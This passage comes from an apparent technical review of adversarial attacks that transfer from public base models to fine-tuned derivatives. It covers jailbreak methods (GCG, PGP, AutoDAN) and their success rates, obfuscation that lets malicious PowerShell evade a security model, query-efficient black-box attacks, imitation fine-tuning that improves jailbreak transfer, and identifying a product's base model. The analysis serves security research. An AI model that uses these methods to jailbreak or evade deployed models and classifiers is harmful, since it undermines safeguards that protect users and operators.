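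Without an attack, the derivatives almost never gave harmful answers to AdvBench requests, and those built on Llama 2 never did. This makes the results easier to interpret than those for Qwen2-VL, where one derivative failed to refuse almost half of the plain requests. It is somewhat unusual for fine-tuned models to remain this safe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe fine-tuning as known to remove safety training even when the data contains nothing harmful. Tan and colleagues' gentle training may explain the difference.

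The language model that judged the answers did not count vague or very short ones as harmful. Two people then checked 50 of the successes on one Llama 2 derivative. They found that 37 contained specific, usable harmful content, while the other 13 were vague or incomplete but not gibberish. If the same proportion holds for all the successes on that derivative, a reported rate of 69 percent means that about half of the requests got usable harmful answers.

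### A standard attack and one designed to transfer

The standard attack is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient). It appends a string to the harmful request and uses the model's gradients to replace words in the string so that a compliant answer becomes more likely. Tan and colleagues ran it on each base model and tested the resulting strings on the fine-tuned versions, then ran it directly on the fine-tuned versions for comparison.

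The paper's own method, PGP (Probe-Guided Projection), searches for wordings that change the base model's internal state in two ways, one typical of jailbreaks that succeed on the base and one typical of jailbreaks that also succeed on its fine-tuned versions. The attacker learns the second by fine-tuning copies of the base or downloading copies that other people have fine-tuned. The table gives results for 100 AdvBench requests, in percent. The figures for derivatives are averages over the five fine-tuned versions of each base.

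| Base model | GCG on the base | GCG carried to derivatives | GCG built on each derivative | PGP on the base | PGP carried to derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 24.4 | 47.4 | 87 | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24 | 9.4 | 29.6 | 82 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34 | 12.4 | 34.8 | 96 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43 | 17.2 | 43.8 | 100 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 48 | 17.8 | 48.4 | 92 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 30.0 | 59.0 | 100 | 86.2 |
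| Gemma 7B | 64 | 24.4 | 65.0 | 100 | 67.2 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 72 | 39.6 | 70.2 | 99 | 85.6 |

The carried figures are transfer success rates, so dividing them by the success rate on the base model gives the share of working jailbreaks that still worked after fine-tuning. This share was 36 to 56 percent for GCG and 67 to 89 percent for PGP.

PGP defeats the base model more often than GCG does, and its prompts survive fine-tuning more often. On Llama 2 7B, it raised success on the base from 45 to 87 percent. If its prompts had survived fine-tuning only as often as GCG's, its success rate on the derivatives would have been about 47 percent. The actual rate was 22 points higher because its prompts survived more often.

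On Llama 2 7B, PGP without access to the derivative had a higher success rate than GCG with full access, 69.6 percent to 47.4 percent. As with Zhang and colleagues' digit classifiers, this mostly reflects a weak direct attack, since an attacker who had the derivative could also run PGP on it. That attacker could expect roughly the 87 percent that PGP reached on the base, since the derivatives differ little from the base. By that estimate, keeping the delta secret lowered PGP's success rate by about 17 points on Llama 2 7B and about 33 on Gemma.

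The choice of direct attack also matters. AutoDAN, which evolves whole readable prompts instead of an appended string, had a 100 percent success rate when Tan and colleagues built its prompts directly on the DeepSeek derivatives. It also beat PGP on the derivatives of Qwen, Qwen2.5 and Baichuan2, but its success rate was only 7.0 percent on those of Llama 2 13B.

Some of PGP's advantage over GCG comes from using the model's internal states to guide the attack. SCAV, an earlier attack, also does this but doesn't consider transfer. When built on the base models, SCAV attacks carried over to the fine-tuned versions 26.2 to 76.4 percent of the time. PGP did better on every base model, by 13 to 42 points. Results were similar on two other sets of harmful requests, where PGP's averages ranged from 54.4 to 93.4 percent.

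### Can the base model's inner states predict transfer?

Tan and colleagues argue that the derivatives inherit these weaknesses, and that the base model's inner states already contain information about which jailbreaks will carry over. They test this with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the vector $h$ computed at one layer when the model processes a prompt. It predicts transfer if

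$$w\cdot h+b>0,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Each training label records whether a GCG prompt worked on both the base and a fine-tuned version. The probe learns from several fine-tuned versions and then makes predictions for one that played no part in its training. From about the 15th layer of Llama 2 7B onwards, it was right about 75 percent of the time. This held even when the unseen version had learned mathematics and the others had not.

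The proposed explanation is that safety training affects a limited set of directions in the model's internal states, and that ordinary fine-tuning leaves these directions largely intact. If so, a prompt that moves the base model's internal state out of those directions should do the same in the fine-tuned version.

However, the 75 percent is hard to interpret because a prompt that fails on the base counts as non-transferring by definition. A probe can therefore do well just by recognising which prompts work on the base. On Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 45 of 100 requests, and about 24 of those successes carried over to a typical derivative. A probe that detected only success on the base would be wrong about the other 21, for an accuracy of about 79 percent. A probe that always predicted that no prompt would transfer would be right about 76 percent of the time.

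If the test set had equal numbers of transferring and non-transferring prompts, always predicting failure would score 50 percent, while a probe that detected only success on the base model would score about 86 percent. These figures are approximate because the probes used a different set of requests, but they show that a probe could reach 75 percent without any information specific to transfer. A more informative test would use only prompts that work on the base model and measure how well the probe predicts which ones still work on the fine-tuned model.

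Some indirect evidence suggests that the transfer directions add information. PGP's success rate against the Llama 2 7B derivative fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset rose from 56 to 66 percent as Tan and colleagues gave those directions more weight. With 100 requests, though, chance alone can move a rate by several points.

A probe that predicts transfer well does not necessarily make a better attack. Two more flexible probes were 80.5 and 82.7 percent accurate, but PGP succeeded on only 2 and 3 percent of requests when it used them. It succeeded on 69 percent with an ordinary linear probe that was 77.4 percent accurate, and on 44 percent with a second kind of linear probe that was 75.3 percent accurate. A probe can predict transfer from any signal that accompanies it, but the attacker needs a direction that causes transfer when the prompt follows it. The linear probe's success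 is evidence that such a direction exists in this case, but the probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful the direction is.

### Prompts built on the wrong base

The weakness does not seem to be purely inherited, because prompts built on one base often worked on derivatives of another. Tan and colleagues ran PGP on each of the eight bases and tried the prompts on derivatives of the other seven, all fine-tuned on Alpaca. Many of these mismatched pairs had success rates above 60 percent, compared with 62 to 83 percent for matched pairs. Prompts built on Llama 2 13B did much worse, averaging about 37 percent on the other families. Prompts built on Qwen worked more often on DeepSeek's derivative than on Qwen's own.

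Much of PGP's success therefore comes from producing strong jailbreaks in general. Attackers still usually did best with the target's own base model, but often by a much smaller margin than a reader would expect from the headline figures.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) finds that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer when it works strongly on the source model and when the two models have similar internal representations. PGP's prompts are very strong, so they can work on models that are only loosely similar to the source. DeepSeek's derivatives may also be easy to jailbreak, since AutoDAN prompts built on the base model worked on them 78.6 percent of the time.

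Weaker attacks depend more on having the right base. Tan and colleagues optimised GCG strings on Llama 2 7B together with Vicuna 7B, a public fine-tuned version of Llama 2. The strings worked 40.2 percent of the time on derivatives of Llama 2 7B, compared with 24.4 percent for strings built on the base alone. They worked 0.6 percent of the time on derivatives of Llama 2 13B, which comes from the same developer and generation, and 1.4 percent on derivatives of Llama 3. They did better on derivatives of some unrelated models, reaching 21.8 percent on Baichuan2's. This is clearer evidence of inheritance than PGP's results, because the same prompts lost nearly all their effect on close relatives that did not share the weights. The gain from adding Vicuna also agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding for images that attacking several near-copies at once makes a jailbreak more likely to work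 on another copy.

### Learning from other versions of the same base

PGP gets its transfer directions from other fine-tuned versions. To attack one of a base model's five derivatives, Tan and colleagues used the other four as practice models. They had trained those four on different data from the target but with the same recipe. An attacker who downloads other people's fine-tuned models would have a less closely matched set.

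The attack didn't need all four practice models. Against the Alpaca version of Llama 2 7B, it succeeded 59 percent of the time with one practice model, 65 percent with two and 67 percent with three. The practice models didn't need to share the target's task either. Against a derivative trained on programming, the attack succeeded 76 percent of the time with three practice models that had no programming data, and 72 percent when one of the three had been trained on it. A popular base model is riskier in this respect because attackers can practice on its many public versions. An attacker who can also query the target succeeds more often.

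### Small changes to the base

In the main experiments, fine-tuning was one pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples at a low learning rate, which took about 45 minutes on eight GPUs for a model with 7 billion weights. Fine-tuning this light changes the base model's weights only slightly, which helps the attacker.

Tan and colleagues also tested derivatives made in several other ways, again with the Alpaca data. One used LoRA matrices that amounted to only about 0.06 percent of the model's weights. Another added reinforcement learning from human feedback after ordinary fine-tuning. In this method, a separate model scores answers by how much people would prefer them, and the chat model trains to raise its score. They also tested quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation. The table shows PGP's transfer success rates across the eight bases.

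| Derivative | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.1% | 62–83% |
| LoRA | 77.0% | 66–85% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 54–76% |
| Fine-tuning, then 8-bit quantization | 76.3% | 62–86% |
| Fine-tuning, then 4-bit quantization | 73.5% | 57–82% |

Only reinforcement learning made a consistent difference, lowering the rate for every base model by 5 to 13 points. LoRA derivatives were about as vulnerable as ordinarily fine-tuned ones, whereas full fine-tuning nearly stopped the attack in Pulfer and colleagues' test on image classifiers. The small difference here would be expected if neither method changed the model much.

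Tan and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data when fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, and report that PGP's success stayed largely stable. This makes it less likely that the result depends on exact training settings. The experiment doesn't cover owners who train on millions of specialised documents or who repeat the developer's safety training with new data.

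PGP succeeded 52 to 64 percent of the time on derivatives of the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Those rates are lower than for the 7- and 8-billion-weight versions, but still high for an attacker with no access to the target. All of these larger derivatives were fine-tuned with LoRA, however, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for full fine-tuning of models that large.

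### Weaknesses that fine-tuning adds

A transfer success rate excludes, by design, any weakness that fine-tuning creates. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) examined such weaknesses in Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model made by further pretraining Llama 3.1 on cybersecurity text and then training it to follow instructions. The task was to decide whether scripts in PowerShell, a language for administering computers, were malicious.

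Foundation-Sec classified ordinary scripts more accurately than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scoring 100 percent against 95.3 percent on 74 matched pairs of malicious and harmless scripts. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that the model had classified correctly, without changing what they did. The first set of rewrites replaced a command with its standard short name, the second assembled the command's name only when the script ran, and the third changed the capitalisation. Foundation-Sec missed 6 of 44 scripts in the first set, 4 of 46 in the second and 9 of 63 in the third, while Llama missed none.

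To find the cause, Fetterman copied internal states from the processing of one script into that of another and disabled parts of the network. Both models detected malicious scripts through much the same route, which Foundation-Sec had inherited from Llama. In the successful evasions, that route still responded to the malicious content, but later computation reversed its effect on the answer. Fetterman attributes the evasions to associations the model learned in security training between particular command names and malicious scripts. These associations helped on ordinary scripts but failed when a name was written in a different form.

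Llama may have looked more robust partly because it leaned towards answering "malicious". Its lower accuracy on ordinary scripts came from false alarms, and its average margin in favour of "malicious" was more than twice Foundation-Sec's, so a rewrite had to do more to change its answer. But this lean would not explain why Foundation-Sec's misses were so concentrated. Four techniques fooled it every time and accounted for 16 of its 19 misses. Each was tested on only four scripts, and Fetterman warns against treating the figures as estimates of how often evasion would work in practice.

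Based on Fetterman's description, Foundation-Sec's developers appear to have added their own instruction training to the plain Llama 3.1 model rather than fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The new weaknesses could therefore come from the security text, the different instruction training, or both.

Changing the model's instructions did not reliably prevent misses. When Fetterman told Foundation-Sec to judge a script by its overall purpose, it stopped missing the scripts with short command names, but its misses on one group of 43 scripts with changed capitalisation rose from 5 to 12.

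An attacker who tried these rewrites only on Llama would have seen every one fail and had no reason to expect them to work on Foundation-Sec. Keeping the delta secret hides a weakness introduced by fine-tuning better than one inherited from the base model. But it protects less against someone who can query the product, because the rewrites are easy to make and common in PowerShell.

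## Adding a limited number of queries to the base model's gradients

Tan and colleagues' attacker never queries the fine-tuned chat model, so each jailbreak has to work the first time. But many private models accept queries from outsiders, and an attacker with black-box access can try an input, see the output and adjust.

An attacker can defeat a classifier with queries alone, but needs a great many of them. ZOO, the black-box attack that needed over 800,000 queries against Rezaei and Liu's face classifier, changes one colour value at a time and records how the output changes. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) reports that ZOO needed more than two million queries on average for an ImageNet picture. An attacker who has the base model already knows most of what those queries would reveal.

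### Estimating only the private part of the gradient

*Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2022, not the Zhou group that built AdvEncoder) describes a way to use this knowledge. The attacker has a public image encoder $h$ and can send pictures to a private classifier $F$, which returns a probability for each class. The attacker has no training data and doesn't need the encoder's original head, so $F$ can have entirely different classes from that head.

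Suppose that the private classifier is the public encoder followed by a secret head, $F(x)=\tilde g(h(x))$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the correct class's probability $F_y$ is

$$\nabla_x F_y(x)=J^{\top}\,\nabla_z\tilde g_y(z),\qquad z=h(x),$$

where $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each feature responds to each colour value. The attacker can compute $J$ exactly from the public weights. Only $\nabla_z\tilde g_y$, the head's sensitivity to each feature, is unknown.

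A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while the encoder in these experiments, a ResNet-18, outputs 512 features. Estimating the whole gradient one value at a time takes at least 150,528 queries per step, but estimating only the unknown part takes about 512, or 294 times fewer. At least 150,016 independent directions of change in the picture have no effect on the features to first order, so the attacker can skip them.

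The attacker can't insert features into the private classifier and can only test it by changing the picture. A change $\delta$ shifts the features by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian, so changes of the same size can shift the features by very different amounts. Suppose a picture has three values and the encoder has two features. The first feature responds to the first value with strength 3, the second feature responds to the second value with strength 1, and the third value affects nothing. If the head's sensitivities are 0.5 and −0.5, the gradient for the picture is $(1.5, -0.5, 0)$. Even without knowing the head, the attacker can tell that the first value is the best one to test and that testing the third would waste a query.

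In a real network, the equivalents of "the first value" are patterns spread over the whole picture. They are the eigenvectors of $J^{\top}J$ with the largest eigenvalues, which give the attack its name. Zhou and colleagues prove that testing these patterns in order is the most efficient use of a fixed number of queries if the attacker knows nothing about the direction of the head's gradient. But an attacker can often guess the direction without any queries, for example by using Musso and colleagues' substitute head, trained on similar data. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an attack that needs fewer queries.

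The attack also saves queries by not measuring the gradient precisely. It takes a small step along each of the 100 strongest patterns, keeping the step if the correct class's probability falls and trying the opposite step if it doesn't. It then recomputes the patterns for the altered picture and starts again.

### How many queries the encoder saves

Zhou and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified pictures in each setting. The table compares their untargeted attack with SimBA-DCT, the best query-only attack they tested. SimBA-DCT tries steps along smooth wave patterns that suit pictures in general. The query counts are averages that include failed attempts. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, with colour values running from 0 to 1.

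| Public encoder's training data | Private classifier | Queries (Eigen / SimBA-DCT) | Success (Eigen / SimBA-DCT) | Size of change (Eigen / SimBA-DCT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 518 / 933 | 98.6% / 98.6% | 3.62 / 3.10 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3, ImageNet | 1,356 / 2,169 | 95.7% / 93.5% | 4.63 / 4.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99 / 436 | 99.8% / 99.4% | 0.47 / 0.57 |
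| ImageNet | ResNet-50, 1,000 WebVision classes absent from ImageNet | 861 / 1,068 | 95.8% / 95.7% | 4.41 / 4.35 |

A length of 3.62 corresponds to a typical change of about 2.4 steps per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale, which is hard to see. But on ImageNet the Eigen attack changed the pictures more than SimBA-DCT did, so it needed fewer queries partly because it accepted a larger perturbation. On CIFAR, it used less than a quarter of the queries and also changed the pictures less. The two CIFAR collections contain similar pictures, which probably explains why the encoder was so useful there. On WebVision, where the network design, training pictures and classes all differed, the attack used 19 percent fewer queries.

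Forcing a chosen wrong answer took far more queries than causing any wrong answer. Against the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the targeted version averaged 4,140 queries and succeeded 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 5,437 queries and 81.3 percent for SimBA-DCT.

The choice of directions mattered as much as access to the encoder. A version that picked features at random and followed the encoder's gradient for each needed 843 queries in the first setting. In the WebVision test it needed 1,375, more than SimBA-DCT, which uses no surrogate.

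These figures also depend on the attacker being able to submit pictures with fractional colour values, which ordinary image files don't store. According to the *Appendix for Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2022), rounding the values to whole numbers raised the average in the first setting from 518 queries to 617.

### When the owner has changed the encoder

The derivation assumes that the private classifier contains the public encoder unchanged. If the owner fine-tuned the encoder, its Jacobian is no longer $J$. The public encoder's strongest patterns may then differ from the private encoder's, and the private encoder may respond to patterns that the attacker never tries.

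Some changes don't matter at all. If fine-tuning only rotated the features, so that the private encoder computed $Rh(x)$ for some rotation $R$, the new Jacobian would be $RJ$, and

$$(RJ)^{\top}(RJ)=J^{\top}R^{\top}RJ=J^{\top}J .$$

Rotating a model's internal vectors would leave the attacker's patterns exactly the same, but Gupta and colleagues showed that such a rotation ruins an attack made directly on those vectors. The Eigen attack avoids this problem because it converts information about the features back into changes to the picture and uses the private classifier's answers to choose the direction of every step.

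The target's answers to queries also limit how much other changes hurt the attack. In a no-box attack, an error in the surrogate's gradient makes the attack fail. With queries, the same error wastes only a query or two on a useless pattern, because the attack keeps only steps that lower the probability on the real target. Fine-tuning the encoder should therefore mostly raise the number of queries needed, and would stop the attack only if the public patterns became nearly useless or the queries ran out.

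Zhou and colleagues didn't test a fine-tuned derivative. All the private classifiers in the table are separately trained networks, so they are harder targets than a derivative with a frozen encoder. In the closest test, the attacker got a copy of a private CIFAR-10 classifier with a random share of its weights set to zero. The researchers then trained a new head on the damaged encoder to measure how useful it still was.

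| Weights kept in the attacker's copy | Accuracy with a new head | Queries | Success | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.19% | 88 | 100% | 0.453 |
| 90% | 86.17% | 85 | 100% | 0.446 |
| 80% | 77.78% | 130 | 99.7% | 0.459 |
| 70% | 69.36% | 195 | 99.9% | 0.560 |
| 60% | 35.36% | 382 | 99.1% | 0.760 |
| 50% | 27.57% | 700 | 92.1% | 0.951 |
| No copy (SimBA-DCT) | n/a | 440 | 99.8% | 0.575 |

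Zhou and colleagues put the break-even point at around 60 percent. At that level the attack used slightly fewer queries than SimBA-DCT but needed a change about a third larger, so the real break-even point is probably a little higher.

Deleting weights is a poor imitation of fine-tuning because it damages the encoder, whereas fine-tuning produces an encoder that works well and differs from the public one. The CIFAR-100 encoder is a better guide. It was trained separately on similar pictures and shared no weights with the private classifier, yet the attack needed only 99 queries with it, compared with 88 with the exact copy. An attack on a fine-tuned version of the attacker's own encoder is therefore unlikely to need many more than 99 queries, unless the owner's pictures are very different from the public ones.

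### Starting from an attack that failed

Suya and colleagues tried a simpler combination. Their attacker has several public classifiers for the same task and sees the private classifier's confidence scores. They tested three ways for the public models to help:

- An adversarial example built on the public models, even one that fails on the private model, might be a better place to start a query attack than the original picture.
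- The private model's answers during a query attack might serve as training data that brings the public models closer to it.
- The public models' gradients might guide the query attack's estimates.

Only starting the query attack from the failed transfer examples helped in general. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it cut the average number of queries by more than 75 percent compared with the best query attacks of the time. On ImageNet, where the attack had to produce a chosen wrong answer, transfer alone succeeded 3.4 percent of the time with a group of public models and at most 0.2 percent with a single one, while the combined attack succeeded nearly every time.

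The attacker's final success rate therefore says little about how well attacks transfer, which shows up in the cost. Suppose a share $p$ of transferred examples work at once, and each of the others needs $q$ further queries. The average cost per picture is

$$1+(1-p)\,q .$$

With $q=500$ and $p=0.034$, this comes to 484 queries. If the attacker has the private model's own base and 80 percent of the examples transfer, it falls to 101. Shared weights should also reduce $q$, because a failed example built on the base should start closer to success.

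An attacker who doesn't care which images the attack works on can use even fewer queries. Suya and colleagues ranked 100 starting images by how easy they seemed to attack and started with the easiest. Getting ten working adversarial examples on ImageNet this way took over 70 percent fewer queries than attacking the images in random order.

The failure of the third idea does not rule out the Eigen attack, which depends on a public model's gradients. Suya and colleagues found that the gradients of the public and private models were almost perpendicular on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and earlier work had found the same on ImageNet. But two perpendicular gradients can still lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ lie in the same plane. Two different heads on one encoder, for example, produce gradients $J^{\top}g_1$ and $J^{\top}g_2$, which may be perpendicular even though both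 are combinations of the same 512 rows of $J$. The Eigen attack takes only these directions from the public model and uses queries to learn how to combine them. A low cosine between the two models' gradients therefore does not show that the public model is useless to an attacker who can query the private one.

### Learning from a chat model's harmless answers

A chat model usually returns text without probabilities, so an attacker can't measure small changes in its output the same way. Tan and colleagues describe three trial-and-error attacks, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, that revise prompts based on the target's replies and don't need the base model. In two of them, a second language model rewrites the prompts.

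The other approach is to use the replies to make a better surrogate. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, an earlier version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They first asked what predicts whether a jailbreak will carry over between two models. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which ranged from 500 million to 70 billion weights. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful they were.

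A jailbreak's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and whether it succeeds depends on the highest. Using the highest score is sensible when an attacker can ask repeatedly, but it makes the success rates higher than they would be in studies that allow one attempt.

To compare two models' internal states, Angell and colleagues fed both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt and each model, the 100 other prompts with the closest internal vectors. Write $G_f$ and $G_{f'}$ for the two models' full lists of neighbouring pairs. The similarity is

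$$m(f,f')=\frac{|G_f\cap G_{f'}|}{|G_f\cup G_{f'}|}.$$

The measure is 1 if the two models have all the same neighbours and 0 if they share none. Like the Eigen attack's patterns, it doesn't change if one model's vectors are a rotated version of the other's. That suits a study of text prompts, which both models receive in the same form.

When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted well whether it would succeed on the other. Results varied among less similar pairs, and some dissimilar models shared many jailbreaks. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights. This correlation could arise simply because similar models often come from the same developer and have had similar safety training.

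Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity on purpose. They collected one model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, without sending it any harmful requests, and fine-tuned a model from another family to imitate them. To keep the second model from losing its own refusals, they mixed in 5,120 examples of it refusing harmful requests. When a Qwen model with 14 billion weights imitated a Gemma model with 27 billion, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of about 44. In two other pairs, the similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

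Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated, both for the fixed set of prompts and for new ones optimised against the imitator. The evidence that similarity causes transfer is good but not conclusive. Angell and colleagues average over the prompts that are strong on the imitator, and training changes which prompts those are, so the before and after figures describe different sets of prompts. This hardly matters to an attacker, because the imitator is a better place to look for jailbreaks either way.

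Most of the rise in similarity came early in training. An attacker might therefore need far fewer than 52,000 answers, although the number would depend on the two models.

It is less clear how much this helps an attacker who already has the target's base model. Imitation within a family, such as a smaller Llama 3 model learning from a larger one, barely changed the similarity. Angell and colleagues suggest that such models are already about as similar as this kind of training can make them, and a base model and its derivative should be closer still. The derivative's answers could still be useful for Tan and colleagues' attack, which learns from practice models fine-tuned on unrelated data. An attacker with query access could fine-tune a practice model on the target's answers instead. In each of the three pairs that Angell and colleagues report on in detail, the two models come from different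 families, so these results don't show how much training on the target's answers would help.

The published version of the study also reports that jailbreaks giving the model a persona transfer far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher. Its explanation is that natural-language prompts act on representations the models share, while ciphers depend on features specific to one model.

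### Hosted services and devices in the attacker's hands

A company that runs its derivative on its own servers can count queries, charge for them and block customers. Suya and colleagues note that each query takes an attacker time, incurs a fee and risks exposure. How much protection a query limit gives depends on the attack. The table uses average query counts from Suya and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues, with assumed rates of 100 queries a day for a service and ten a second for a device.

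| Attack on one ImageNet picture | Queries | Hosted service | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt with a transferred picture | 1 | Immediate | Immediate |
| Eigen attack, any wrong answer | 518 | 5 days | 52 seconds |
| Eigen attack, chosen wrong answer | 4,140 | 41 days | 7 minutes |
| ZOO | 2,000,000 | 55 years | 2.3 days |

A daily query limit makes ZOO impractical but doesn't stop an adversarial image that transfers on the first attempt. It slows attacks that combine queries with a public model, though an attacker with several accounts can shorten the delay.

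Monitoring should work better against these attacks than a query limit does. The Eigen attack sends hundreds of pictures whose differences are far too small to see, and a service that compares incoming pictures could notice. Someone collecting a chat model's answers to ordinary questions would be much harder to spot, because the questions needn't resemble one another and a filter for harmful requests wouldn't flag them. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on refusals trained into the weights and should add separate classifiers that check inputs and outputs.

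If a service returns only its answer, without probabilities, the Eigen attack loses the signal it follows. Attacks that use only the label usually need many more queries, because they start from an image the model already misclassifies and move it gradually towards the original. A public model helps here too. In *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) used a pretrained surrogate to guide a label-only attack and reported a significant reduction in queries.

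The owner of a phone or camera can disconnect it from the network and query its model for as long as they like. Secure hardware can hide the private weights, but the device must still return outputs to be useful. If every unit contains the same private model, an attacker can buy one, refine an adversarial example on it, and use that example against the others. Designs that keep a frozen public encoder in ordinary memory and hide only the head exactly match the assumption behind the Eigen attack.

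*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), which introduced the TEESlice design, tested two attacks: model stealing and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). Neither attack involves fooling the model, so the results don't show how well the design would resist the Eigen attack.

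## Identifying which open model a product was built on

Nearly every attack described so far assumes that the attacker knows which public model the owner started from. Using a closely related model may not be enough, since text jailbreaks built on Llama 2 7B and its public relative Vicuna almost never worked on derivatives of Llama 2 13B. The owner may announce the base model, or its licence may require the owner to name it. A technical slip may also reveal it, such as a model name left in the product's network traffic. Otherwise, the attacker can run a provenance test, which compares the product's answers with those of candidate base models.

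Many developers openly name the base model they used. People who upload a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, can label it with the model it came from. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) treated these labels as their most reliable evidence of a model's origin. But the labels cover models that anyone can download, and the owner of a private fine-tuned model has no need to publish a label.

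### How the base of Composer 2 came to light

In March 2026 Cursor, a company that sells an AI programming tool, launched a coding model, Composer 2. The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer discovered this within hours by routing the tool's traffic through a program that displays each request and reading the model's name in the requests. *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* reports that the name included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's own employees with the discovery.

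Both companies confirmed that Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Cursor continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining, mostly on code, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base.

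The licence may also have required Cursor to name Kimi. *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* describes it as permissive, with the unusual condition that products above a certain size must credit the model. A rule like this requires the products with the most users to disclose their base model, and those products are also attractive targets.

The Composer case shows that a base can become known without any test of the model's behaviour, but it isn't evidence that attacks on Kimi K2.5 would work on Composer 2. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. Tan and colleagues attacked chat models that had changed far less from their bases, so their transfer rates are a poor guide to Composer 2.

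### Recognising an image classifier's base

The 2018 study of student and teacher networks included a test for recognising the teacher. Like Rezaei and Liu's attack, the test exploits the new last layer, but it drives the features to zero instead of making one of them very large.

For each candidate base model, the attacker makes an image that brings all the features just below the last layer close to zero. If the private classifier is that base with a new last layer, the weighted sums of these features are also close to zero, so each class score is roughly the constant that the layer adds. These constants are usually small, so the classifier gives every class about the same probability. If the classifier has a different base, the image produces ordinary features, and one class usually stands out.

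Suppose a classifier has five classes, with constants of 0.01, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and −0.01. An image made for the right base gives each class a probability of about 20 percent. An image made for the wrong base might give scores of 3, 0.5, −1, 1 and −2, which puts the first class at about 80 percent. The 2018 study measured this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that is zero when all shares are equal. The candidate whose images give the most even probabilities is probably the base.

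The test takes only a few queries per candidate model, but it requires the output probabilities, not just the winning label. It also requires that the owner froze every layer below the last. If the owner retrained the encoder, an image that produces all-zero features in the public network will generally not produce them in the private one.

### Counting shared next words

A fine-tuned language model usually has the same output vocabulary as its base, so a tester can compare the two models' answers directly. Nikolić and colleagues designed their test for people with a legitimate interest in a model's origin. A developer may suspect that a company has fine-tuned the developer's model in breach of its licence and claimed to have trained it from scratch. An auditor who finds a flaw in a base model may need to know which of an organisation's products inherited it. Both may be able to query the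 suspect model without seeing its weights, and an attacker with black-box access is in the same position.

The tester collects $T$ unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, avoiding famous phrases that every model would complete the same way. The suspect model $g$ and the candidate base $f$ each predict the next word (strictly the next token, which may be only part of a word). Their similarity is the share of sentences on which they agree:

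$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_j)=g(x_j)\big].$$

No fixed level of agreement proves descent, because unrelated models often choose the same word. Among the small pretrained models in the study, pairs of models agreed on an average of 33 percent of sentences, and two sizes of GPT-2 agreed on 64 percent. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with *control models*, which have similar abilities to the candidate but are not ancestors of the suspect. The candidate passes only if its agreement with the suspect is significantly higher than that of every control.

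#### A worked example

Suppose the suspect agrees with the candidate on 60 percent of 1,000 next words and with the closest control on 40 percent. The usual test for comparing two measured proportions divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce:

$$z=\frac{\mu-\mu_c}{\sqrt{2\bar{\mu}(1-\bar{\mu})/T}}=\frac{0.6-0.4}{\sqrt{2\times0.5\times0.5/1000}}\approx 8.9 ,$$

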